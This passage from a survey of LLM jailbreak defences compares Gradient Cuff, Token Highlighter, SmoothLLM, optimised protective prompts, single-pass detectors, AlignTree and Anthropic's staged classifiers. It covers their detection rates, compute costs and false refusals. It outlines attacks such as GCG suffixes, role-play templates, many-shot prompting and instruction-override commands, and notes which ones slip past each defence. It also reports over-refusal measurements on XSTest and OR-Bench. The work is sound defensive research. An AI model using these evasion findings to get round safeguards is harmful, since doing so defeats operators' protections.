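In the same test, the threshold was 131 on Vicuna and 429 on Llama 2, so a typical shift of 13 percentage points was enough to block a prompt on Vicuna, compared with 42 on Llama 2. A threshold chosen for one model may be badly wrong for another. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 100 when they ran Gradient Cuff as a baseline for their own detector. That is less than a quarter of the value for Llama 2, so Gradient Cuff may have blocked more harmless prompts than its developers intended.

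Random variation between samples can also produce a high score. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time and the nudges make no difference, two samples of ten answers will still tend to have different refusal rates. The prompt will score about 180, enough for Gradient Cuff to block it on Vicuna. The second stage therefore catches prompts that get inconsistent answers as well as those with a steep slope. This may help detection, since models rarely refuse harmless prompts, but it is a different effect from the one in the premise.

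However, sampling noise cannot explain the GCG results. Even at a 50% refusal rate, where the noise is greatest, it would produce a score of only about 230. Three quarters of the GCG prompts on Vicuna scored above 557, so the nudges must have changed the answers. For attacks with lower scores, repeating the second stage with unaltered copies of the prompt could separate the effect of the nudges from sampling noise.

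### How much the slope adds

Hu and colleagues also ran Gradient Cuff without its second stage. The detection rates below are averages over six kinds of attack and count the model's own refusals as detections. The 1% and 5% limits are the false refusal rates they allowed when setting the threshold.

| Model | Version | Detection rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | First stage only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
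| Vicuna | Both stages, 1% limit | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna | Both stages, 5% limit | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 2 | First stage only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 | Both stages, 1% limit | 79.7% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 | Both stages, 5% limit | 88.3% | 2.2% |

Vicuna refused 23.3% of these attacks without any defence, so the first stage added only about six percentage points and the second added nearly 45. The second stage matters less on Llama 2, which refuses more often without a defence. The false refusal rates come from 100 harmless prompts, tested with five random seeds, so the rise from 0.8% to 3.4% on Vicuna amounts to two or three prompts.

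Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Vicuna with the 5% limit, Gradient Cuff detected 89% of GCG prompts and 100% of Base64 prompts, but 57% of prompts from TAP and 49% from AutoDAN, both of which write readable prompts. A fluent jailbreak can apparently still work when its embeddings are changed slightly, as it can after a few typos. The premise therefore holds best for suffix attacks, although Gradient Cuff also catches many others.

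### Refusals identified by keyword

Everything in Gradient Cuff depends on recognising refusals, which it does by checking for a short list of English phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I apologize", "I cannot" and "I am unable to". An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of them anywhere.

This rule can block harmless prompts. If a user asks for a letter apologising to the neighbours for a noisy party, most of the answers will probably contain "I apologize" or "I'm sorry", and the first stage will block the request. The list can also miss real refusals, such as "That would be illegal, and I won't help" or a refusal in German. Refusals in other languages matter because one of the six attacks translates the requests.

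An apology for failing to understand also counts as a refusal. This may have contributed to the perfect score on Base64, since a model that cannot read the perturbed string may well begin its reply with "I'm sorry".

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) describes a similar weakness in safety filters that look for fixed words in a model's output. If the word list is incomplete, the filter will miss some harmful cases and misclassify some benign ones.

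The keyword rule also counts useless answers as successful attacks. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) recommends reporting non-refusal and actual compliance rates separately. But even the non-refusal rate depends on judgment. In that study, decisions about how to apply the grading rubric, made after the answers had been labelled, raised the rate by 16.3 percentage points with the same grader.

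Hu and colleagues used the same keyword list to run the detector and to score it, so any systematic error in the list affects both. They therefore repeated the scoring with GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2 as judges. Attack success fell when judged by GPT-4, as described earlier, and Llama Guard 2 gave a similar result on Vicuna, where the success rate fell from 42.5% to 11.7%. The keyword list therefore does not account for all of the improvement, although it partly determines the exact detection rates.

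### Two tests of instability

Like Gradient Cuff, SmoothLLM alters the prompt and samples the model's answers. It takes a majority vote among the answers to the altered copies, whereas Gradient Cuff compares them with the answers to the original prompt.

Suppose a model never refuses a jailbreak in its original form but refuses it 30% of the time when the prompt is perturbed. SmoothLLM will usually let the jailbreak through, because most of the answers in its vote still comply. In Gradient Cuff, a shift of 30 percentage points gives a score of about 300, well above the threshold on Vicuna but below the higher threshold on Llama 2. Gradient Cuff can act on a smaller shift because the operator calibrates its threshold on harmless prompts, whereas a majority vote always requires half of the answers to be refusals.

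When both methods generated 110 answers per prompt, Gradient Cuff stopped 1.8 times as many attacks on Vicuna as SmoothLLM, though part of that lead comes from tolerating more refusals of harmless prompts. Gradient Cuff also doesn't change the answers to prompts it allows, whereas SmoothLLM always returns an answer to a damaged copy of the prompt. An operator could get some of the same benefit by giving SmoothLLM an adjustable threshold, but its answers to honest users would still be worse.

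### How Token Highlighter works

Token Highlighter comes from the same three researchers. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. They define an "affirmation loss" for a fixed reply $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this":

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

This loss comes directly from the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of $y$, without sampling or keyword search, so backpropagation can calculate its exact gradient in one forward and one backward pass. The loss resembles GradSafe's, but taking the gradient over the prompt's embeddings gives a separate result for each prompt token.

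The method then has three steps:

1. It measures the influence of each token as the length of that token's gradient, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \rVert$, where $x_i$ is the token's embedding.
2. It selects the most influential tokens, by default a quarter of the prompt.
3. It multiplies their embeddings by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the model answers the altered prompt.

In a prompt of 60 tokens, the method would shrink the embeddings of 15. With $\beta$ at 0.3, an embedding that began (0.4, −0.2, …) would become (0.12, −0.06, …). Hu and colleagues call this "soft removal". Setting $\beta$ to 0 would reduce the embeddings to zero, which resembles the deletions in Erase-and-Check and lowers the quality of ordinary answers more than soft removal does.

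Token Highlighter has no threshold and does not classify prompts as attacks. It alters every prompt, including harmless ones, and relies on the model to refuse once the tokens that led it to comply are weakened. Like SmoothLLM, it therefore cannot protect a model that would answer the harmful request without a jailbreak.

The length of a gradient shows how strongly a token affects the reply, but not in which direction. The defence could therefore select a token that makes "Sure" much less likely, and weakening that token could help the attacker. The published examples suggest this is not usually a problem. In the GCG prompts, all the selected tokens were in the suffix. In the TAP prompts, many were in the role-play, the story or an instruction to begin by agreeing. In harmless prompts and plain harmful requests, the selected tokens were mostly question words, "Please" and punctuation, which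 a model can do without.

### Token Highlighter's results

The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna for 100 harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 2. AIM is a hand-written role-play template. The many-shot attack precedes the request with 32 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies. For the third column, the researchers shrank randomly chosen tokens instead of the most influential ones. The figures come from *Token Highlighter* (2024), a longer version of the paper.

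| Attack | No defence | Random tokens | Most influential tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 87% | 49% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 89% | 72% | 1% |
| AIM | 85% | 75% | 5% |
| Many-shot | 66% | 29% | 0% |
| PAIR | 48% | 50% | 27% |
| TAP | 63% | 55% | 38% |
| Average | 73.0% | 55.0% | 14.2% |

Choosing tokens by their gradients matters, since shrinking random tokens stopped far fewer attacks. PAIR and TAP were the hardest attacks to stop. They rewrite each request individually, so their effect may be spread over more of the prompt than the quarter of tokens that the defence shrinks. On Llama 2, which is harder to jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 11.5% to 1.8%.

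To measure the effect on ordinary use, the researchers had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to harmless instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna's answers won 77.2% of the comparisons without the defence and 69.8% with it. Llama 2's win rate fell only from 76.3% to 74.7%.

The exact affirmative sentence hardly mattered. Replacing the default with "Here is" left the average attack success rate on Vicuna at 14.5%. The choice of $\beta$ mattered a great deal:

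| $\beta$ on Vicuna | Average attack success | AIM success | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.2% | 5% | 69.8% |
| 0.4 | 46.3% | 85% | 75.1% |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 88% | 77.2% |

The role-play template worked as well at 0.4 as it did without a defence, but it almost never worked at 0.3. The researchers used 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2 to balance safety against quality. If they chose these values using the same attacks and instructions as in the headline result, that result somewhat overstates the defence's performance. An operator with a different model would have to find a suitable value, and a small error could remove most of the protection.

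They also report that Token Highlighter beats Gradient Cuff, but they give Gradient Cuff's attack success rate as 24.3% in the text and 40.8% in the full table of the longer version.

Others have used the influence scores without the shrinking step. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* shows which parts of a prompt matter most to an affirmative reply. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) applies the scores to documents a model retrieves, to find answers planted by an attacker.

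### Optimising protective text in advance

An operator can also leave the user's message unchanged and wrap it in instructions to answer responsibly, as Self-Reminder does. On the six attacks above, Self-Reminder lowered Vicuna's average attack success rate from 73.0% to 42.7%. Adding Token Highlighter with $\beta$ at 0.3 lowered the rate to 2.3%, but the share of comparisons won fell from 68.4% to 53.6%.

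People wrote Self-Reminder's instructions by hand. Two other methods use gradients to search for protective text, which may be as unreadable as a GCG suffix. The search runs once, before deployment, and the operator then adds the same text to every prompt without calculating more gradients.

Robust Prompt Optimization produces a suffix of 20 tokens. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat the search as a contest between an attack $A$ and a protective suffix $s$:

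$$\min_s\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}\big(A^*(x), s\big), \qquad A^* = \arg\min_A\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}\big(A(x), s\big)$$

Each loss is the negative log-probability of a reply, either a refusal or an agreement. The right-hand side picks the attack that makes agreement most likely despite the current suffix, and the left-hand side then changes the suffix to make a refusal more likely. Tokens are discrete, so the program cannot move them along the gradient. Instead, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best.

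Zhou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of this on Llama 2 with 25 harmful requests. They used GCG, PAIR and a set of hand-written jailbreaks, and reconsidered which attack to apply every 50 rounds. The whole search took a few hours. They then tested the suffix on two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The results for PAIR differ greatly between the two:

| Model | PAIR success on JailbreakBench, without and with the suffix | PAIR success on HarmBench, without and with the suffix |
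|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 82%, 16% | 50.3%, 32.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4%, 0% | 9.4%, 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76%, 6% | 36.3%, 29.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50%, 6% | 33.8%, 31.2% |

The suffix nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-4 in one benchmark but made little difference in the other. HarmBench covers more kinds of request, such as copyright infringement, and the benchmarks judge answers differently, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. The suffix also gave Vicuna little protection against the hand-written jailbreaks, lowering their success rate from 79% to 70%, even though the search had included attacks of that kind. The 6% figure for GPT-4 therefore does not reliably predict how well the suffix would work elsewhere.

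The paper includes a theorem about attacks that the suffix was not optimised against. Zhou and colleagues explain that the protection may weaken if the new attack is stronger than those used in the search. But in the formula as printed, the guaranteed improvement grows with the probability that the new attack is stronger. This contradicts their explanation, so the formula provides no usable guarantee.

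Adding the suffix lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, from 6.57 to 5.96. GPT-4's score fell less, from 9.32 to 9.20. The model sometimes mentioned the strange suffix in its answer, mainly when the request was short, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer prompts.

Prompt Adversarial Tuning puts its protective text at the start of the prompt. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, alternate between improving a 20-token attack string and a 15-token protective prefix. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they include harmless questions in the search. The prefix minimises

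$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the loss on a normal answer to a harmless question. A larger $\alpha$ protects ordinary use at the expense of safety.

On Vicuna, the prefix reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8%, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.55 to 6.68. AutoDAN succeeded only 5% of the time and PAIR 1%, although Zhou and colleagues had suggested that the method might not transfer well because it trains only against a GCG-style string. The prefix must therefore do more than cancel one type of suffix, probably by making refusals more likely in general.

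Both kinds of protective text work on models other than those used in the search, so an operator can use them without access to the protected model's weights or embeddings. A prefix that Mo and colleagues optimised on two versions of Vicuna cut PAIR's success rate from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5 and from 34% to 2% on GPT-4. It also lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 8.77.

The attackers in these tests did not know the prefix. When Mo and colleagues let them optimise against it on Vicuna, 18% to 37% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the method.

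## What each defence costs to run

A protective prefix or suffix adds 15 to 20 tokens to each prompt, whereas a full Gradient Cuff check requires the model to write 110 answers. A defence's computation affects how many GPUs (the processors that run language models) a busy service needs, its delay affects how long each user waits, and its memory use limits which models fit on a given GPU. Some defences need engineering work because the software that serves language models is built for forward passes. Others need a search or a trained classifier before they can run.

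### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb puts a forward pass at 2 operations per weight for each token (one multiplication and one addition) and a backward pass at 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use the forward half of this rule and leave out the work that grows with the length of the text. For a model with seven billion weights and a prompt of 300 tokens, a forward pass takes

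$$2 \times 7{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 300 = 4.2 \text{ trillion operations}$$

and a backward pass takes another 8.4 trillion.

The model does about as much arithmetic to write a token as to read one. If a typical answer has 200 tokens, the undefended model processes 500 tokens per request, which takes 7 trillion operations.

| Task | Tokens processed | Operations | Relative to one ordinary answer |
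|---|---|---|---|
| One perplexity score | 300 forward | 4.2 trillion | 0.6 |
| One GradSafe check | 300 forward and backward | 12.6 trillion | 1.8 |
| Ten SmoothLLM answers | 5,000 forward | 70 trillion | 10 |
| 110 Gradient Cuff answers | 55,000 forward | 770 trillion | 110 |

Calculating perplexity usually takes less compute than the table suggests. If the protected model calculates it, it can use the forward pass it already runs to answer the prompt. A separate small model also takes little compute. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would need only 0.07 trillion operations.

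SmoothLLM gives the user one of its ten answers, so it adds the compute of the other nine. Gradient Cuff could save much more compute, because its 110 answers respond to only 11 versions of the prompt. The model could read each version once and reuse the result for ten answers, which would reduce the total to 25,300 tokens, or 354 trillion operations. Most refusals begin with a stock phrase, so the operator could also stop each answer after 20 tokens. That would reduce the total to 77 trillion operations, still 11 times as many as an ordinary answer takes.

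The amount of compute Erase-and-Check needs depends on how many shortened versions of a prompt it tests, from 21 to many thousands in the earlier examples, and on the size of its safety filter.

### Backward passes and sampled answers

The overhead of defences labelled "gradient-based" comes from one of two very different sources. GradSafe, SafeQuant and Token Highlighter run a backward pass, while Gradient Cuff samples answers.

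A backward pass takes little time compared with writing a long answer, because the GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt together. The main demand is on memory. In ordinary use, a model discards most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. The gradient also has one number for every weight, so with seven billion weights and two bytes per number it takes up 14 GB, as much as the model itself. A program can save memory by comparing each layer's gradient with GradSafe's references and discarding it before moving to the next layer. The references, about 200,000 slices of at least 4,096 numbers each, take up at least another 1.6 GB.

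Serving software makes GradSafe's gradients harder to compute. It often stores weights in compressed formats that do not support backward passes. It also processes many users' prompts together, and ordinary backpropagation sums their weight gradients. GradSafe needs a separate gradient for each prompt, so the operator must check prompts one at a time or write code that keeps the gradients separate.

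Token Highlighter avoids the second problem because each prompt has its own embeddings, and therefore its own gradient. It still has to carry the gradient back through the layers, but it doesn't need gradients for the weights, which take about half the work of a backward pass. Its backward pass could therefore take about 4.2 trillion operations instead of 8.4 trillion. Afterwards, though, the model has to process the altered prompt from the start.

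SafeQuant uses gradients from only the last five transformer blocks. On a model with 32 blocks, the backward pass could stop after those five, which would reduce it to roughly 1.3 trillion operations. Padakandla and colleagues' appendix describes how the method's computation grows with input size but gives no running times, so it is unclear how much delay the clustering adds.

### Gradient Cuff's measured cost

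Hu and colleagues timed several defences on Vicuna 7B, using a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. They ran one query ten times and averaged the results:

| Defence | Time per query | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 s | 26.10 GB |
| Perplexity filter | 0.44 s | 26.10 GB |
| SmoothLLM, 110 copies | 4.24 s | 42.75 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 4.59 s | 42.36 GB |

SmoothLLM appears almost as slow as Gradient Cuff because the researchers had it generate as many answers. Robey and colleagues usually used no more than 20 copies of a prompt. In a separate test on Llama 2, generating ten answers took 0.97 seconds, so SmoothLLM with ten copies would probably take about a second.

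On Llama 2, a full Gradient Cuff check generated 110 times as many answers as the undefended model but took only 11.2 times as long, because it generated them in batches. To write each token, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single answer. In a batch, the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token of every answer. Hu and colleagues reached the 11.2 figure by trying batches of 1 to 110 answers.

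However, batching saves time only when the GPU has spare capacity. On a busy server, other users' prompts already fill the batches, and the 110 answers compete with them for capacity. The number of operations is then a better guide to the load on the server than a timing on an idle machine.

Batching also explains the extra 16 GB of memory. While writing an answer, the model stores two vectors per layer for every token so that it does not have to process the earlier text again. Vicuna 7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The undefended model's 26 GB suggests that the researchers used four bytes per number, which comes to about 1 MB per token. The extra memory would then hold about 15,000 tokens, or 140 for each of the 110 answers, including the prompt. The answers were therefore probably short, and longer ones would take more time and memory.

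Gradient Cuff stops early when its first stage blocks a prompt. On Llama 2, handling such a prompt took 0.97 seconds, compared with 0.42 seconds for an ordinary answer.

This early exit barely lowers the average number of answers needed for a harmless prompt. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the first stage blocked only about 1% of harmless prompts, so nearly every honest user waits for the full check. If 99% of harmless prompts need 110 answers and 1% need ten, the average is 109.

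### Why timings differ between studies

Wang and colleagues measured the delay and memory that 13 versions of published guardrails added to Llama 3 8B, then converted the results to a common scale. The table reverses that scale, so 0 is the lowest overhead among the 13 and 100 is the highest.

| Defence | Extra delay | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 3 | 27 |
| GradSafe | 13 | 66 |
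| SmoothLLM | 18 | 1 |
| Gradient Cuff | 76 | 0 |

Gradient Cuff was by far the slowest of these four, and GradSafe needed the most memory, as one would expect from their methods. The perplexity filter used extra memory because Wang and colleagues ran it on a separate copy of Llama 2 7B. If that copy took about 14 GB, GradSafe would have needed roughly 33 GB on top of the protected model, which would rule out many GPUs.

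Wang and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff used almost no extra memory, whereas Hu and colleagues measured 16 GB. Both results could be right, because the two teams may have used different batch sizes. Generating answers in smaller batches takes longer but needs less memory.

Timings for SmoothLLM differ even more between studies. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.3 to 19.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies on Llama 2 7B, depending on the kind of edit. That is about two seconds per answer, compared with 0.04 seconds in Hu and colleagues' test. Longer answers and less batching probably explain most of this fiftyfold difference. Timings can therefore be used to compare defences within one study, but not across studies.

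The delay a defence adds also depends on the mix of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that some guardrails made responses to attacks faster, because the model doesn't generate an answer when a prompt is blocked. A defence can therefore look fast on a test set full of attacks but still slow down ordinary use.

Average time per prompt is also a poor guide to how long the user waits for the first word. Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. SmoothLLM has to generate and judge responses to its copies of the prompt before it can show anything, and Gradient Cuff has to finish its check, but a perplexity filter can let the answer begin almost at once.

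### Detecting attacks in a single pass

Hu and colleagues' method detects more attacks when it samples more answers, but this takes more computation. They call the trade-off between protection and computation "inevitable", though they say it could be improved. Several other detectors, however, use calculations that the model performs anyway.

Candogan and colleagues' Single-pass Detection detects jailbreaks from the probabilities of the first few tokens of the model's answer. They noticed that a model answering a harmless prompt usually has one or two likely choices for the first token, whereas a jailbreak tends to leave it with more. Their detector records the negative log-probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions and passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, the same type of classifier that SafeQuant uses.

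The model takes several steps to write five tokens, but it would take the same steps to answer the prompt without a defence. On Llama 2, the check took 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.39 seconds for a perplexity filter. Both methods need about one pass, so the difference probably comes from their implementations.

On Llama 2, the detector caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and all AutoDAN attacks while flagging 0.25% of ordinary instructions, which suggests that a high detection rate doesn't have to mean many false alarms. Every attack in the test had succeeded against the undefended model, so the detection rates don't include the model's own refusals. On Vicuna 13B, however, the detector caught 79% of PAIR attacks and flagged 12.5% of ordinary instructions. The researchers had also trained it on other examples of the same attacks. The best evidence that it can handle less familiar attacks is a small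 test on PAP, which uses persuasion. After training on only five PAP prompts, the detector caught 21 of 25.

The method can also work on closed models, without access to the weights, if the provider makes token probabilities available. The online interfaces for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini revealed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead of five. They caught between 85% and 91% of the attacks, with false refusal rates of about 10% to 13%.

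### AlignTree

AlignTree (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) combines two signals from the model's hidden activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The first is how far the activations point along a "refusal direction", found by comparing average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The second comes from support vector machines trained on activations at particular layers and token positions.

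For a model with 32 layers, the researchers train 256 of these machines and keep the 16 most accurate. Their outputs, plus one refusal score per layer, give 48 numbers for each prompt. A random forest of 50 small decision trees uses these numbers to decide whether to block the prompt. Running the forest takes very little computation, and training the whole system takes about three minutes for the largest models tested, which have up to 12 billion weights.

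Goren and colleagues timed the defences on four sets of harmless questions, where blocked attacks could not shorten the run. The table gives the average number of seconds for 100 questions:

| Model | No defence | AlignTree | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4 | 23.4 | 32.5 | 419.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 110.3 | 124.1 | 134.3 | 536.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 961.3 | 979.0 | 1,003.2 | 1,916.6 |

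AlignTree can't actually speed up Llama, since the model still has to answer the same questions and refused almost none of them. The faster times measured with it are probably due to random differences in answer length. The Gemma timings varied much less between question sets and are probably more reliable. In those tests, AlignTree's overhead was 2% on the larger model and 12% on the smaller one. The paper calls the increase "negligible" in one place and "non-negligible" in another, and either could be fair depending on the model.

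AlignTree protected best against attacks that resembled its training data. On Gemma 3 4B, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 36% to 13% and AutoDAN's from 16% to 0%, and its training data included other examples of both attacks. It made little difference to two kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. Requests for malicious software succeeded 31% of the time without AlignTree and 29% with it, and the success rate of commands to ignore earlier instructions went from 54% to 55%. AlignTree did help against these prompts on some other models, so the lack of training examples cannot fully explain the results on Gemma.

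### What the cheap detectors need in advance

Single-pass Detection and AlignTree need little compute to run, partly because their developers did more work beforehand. Candogan and colleagues trained the Single-pass Detection classifier for Llama 2 on 200 successful attacks and 400 harmless prompts. Someone has to generate such attacks for each protected model and update the set as new kinds appear. Finding a single GCG suffix can take hundreds of rounds of optimisation, which may use more compute than training the classifier.

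Gradient Cuff needs no attacks for training, but it needs harmless prompts to set its threshold. Running it on 1,000 of them requires the model to generate up to 110,000 answers. GradSafe needs only four reference prompts. Finding a protective suffix takes a few hours. The suffix then adds 20 tokens to each prompt, which takes about 0.28 trillion extra operations on a model with seven billion weights.

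The trade-off is therefore partly between extra computation on every prompt and preparation in advance. An operator with millions of users would usually prefer to prepare once, even if it takes a lot of work, while someone running a small model for a few people might accept a slower defence that needs no training data.

### Probes and separate classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more than the academic studies have about what defences cost in commercial use. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise dangerous exchanges, using synthetic examples based on written rules. They show how far an operator can reduce the cost of screening, although they are neither surface-cue nor gradient-based defences.

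A separate classifier can be expensive even if it is smaller than the model it protects. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25%. The best alternative that reused the protected model's own calculations added only one layer's worth of work, which would be about 3% in a 32-layer model.

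A linear probe needs even less computation. It multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds the results to get a harm score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would take 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

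A probe's score can jump on a single harmless token, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training so that only a sustained signal counts as harmful. In use, they keep a running average instead, which requires storing one number.

A probe was tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe performed better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a reason not to let it block anything by itself.

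### Staged classifiers

Anthropic's newer systems let a cheap classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. If the first classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In Cunningham and colleagues' first staged system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one ($c_1 \approx c_2/3$) and passed about 10% of traffic to it ($p \approx 0.10$). On average, the system therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of this, so making the larger classifier more efficient would have saved little.

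The next version replaced the first classifier with a probe that takes almost no compute. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so average compute fell to about 0.055 times $c_2$, an eighth of what it had been. For those exchanges, the system combined both scores to make the final decision.

| System | Cost of safeguards, first generation = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
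|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The middle column gives the cost of each system's safeguards as a percentage of the first system's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. The final 3.5 therefore means 3.5% of what the first system cost. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the additional cost of the first generation as "moderate", and Anthropic later put it at 23.7% of the model's computing cost. In January 2026, Anthropic put the overhead of the newest system in the table at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This roughly matches the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%. The same second-stage classifier would add a larger percentage on a smaller, cheaper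 model.

The second row of the table shows a trade-off. Reading the prompt and answer together roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but made the safeguards use 50% more compute. The later systems used much less compute without losing that protection. Hu and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, although any defence has some downside.

The vulnerability rates are less certain than the costs. The tests of these systems used different Claude models, target questions and rewards. The last rate is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so one more would have doubled it. The tests also covered only questions about weapons capable of mass harm. A defence against every kind of harmful request might need to pass on far more traffic, which would increase its cost.

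Staging could also reduce the computation that gradient-based checks need. Gradient Cuff already has two stages, but it stops early for prompts that the model mostly refuses, whereas Anthropic's system stops early for harmless ones. If a probe sent only 5.5% of prompts to Gradient Cuff, the average number of sampled answers per prompt would fall from about 110 to about six. The combined system would miss any attack that either the probe or Gradient Cuff failed to flag.

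## False refusals of harmless prompts

Most chatbot prompts are harmless, so a defence with a low false refusal rate can still block far more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose that a service receives a million prompts and that one in every thousand is an attack, though the true rate will differ between services. On Vicuna, Hu and colleagues measured Gradient Cuff's detection rate at 74.3% and its false refusal rate at 3.4%, both including the model's own refusals. At those rates, the system would block 743 of the 1,000 attacks and about 34,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 2% of the blocked prompts would be attacks.

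In general, if a share $r$ of prompts are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false refusal rate is $f$, the share of blocked prompts that are attacks is

$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, 18% of the prompts Gradient Cuff blocks would be attacks, given its detection and false refusal rates. If one in ten thousand were, the share would be 0.2%. At the assumed frequency of one in a thousand, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half of the blocked prompts to be attacks.

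Measuring a very low false refusal rate would take thousands of harmless prompts, and Hu and colleagues used 100. SmoothLLM refused none of them on Vicuna, but a defence that wrongly refuses 3% of harmless prompts would also refuse none in about one in 20 such tests.

At a rate of 3.4%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts has an even chance of at least one refusal if refusals are random. But refusals probably depend on the topic. A nurse who asks about overdoses will be refused more often than someone who asks for recipes, and an average over ordinary prompts hides the difference.

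### Harmless questions with alarming words

Zhang and colleagues use the term "pseudo-malicious prompts" for harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about baking a bomb-shaped cake. Two public test sets consist mostly of these questions.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech. Others have a harmless target ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), take place in a video game or ask about history. The 200 unsafe questions are slightly altered versions of safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. A detector that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both questions the same way and get one of them wrong.

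The largest Llama 2 model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning the model is too sensitive to particular words. These refusals came from the model alone, but SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff both rely on the model's refusals and may therefore repeat some of its mistakes.

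XSTest has become easy for newer models, according to Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*. They built a much larger set of 80,000 prompts in three steps:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories.
2. Mixtral rewrote each request as five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and the researchers kept those that passed.

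OR-Bench also includes about 1,000 especially hard harmless prompts, which several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful ones to catch models that answer everything. Among 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The automatic vote makes some mistakes. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. By correctly flagging those prompts, even a perfect detector could appear to have a false refusal rate of nearly 2% on OR-Bench.

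### How existing detectors treat them

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. They then replaced those prompts with 500 from OR-Bench. The last column gives the detection rate for GCG attacks.

| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
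|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | Verdict of a second language model | 4% | 55% | 99% |
| HSF | Activations in the last layer | 5% | 32% | 38% |
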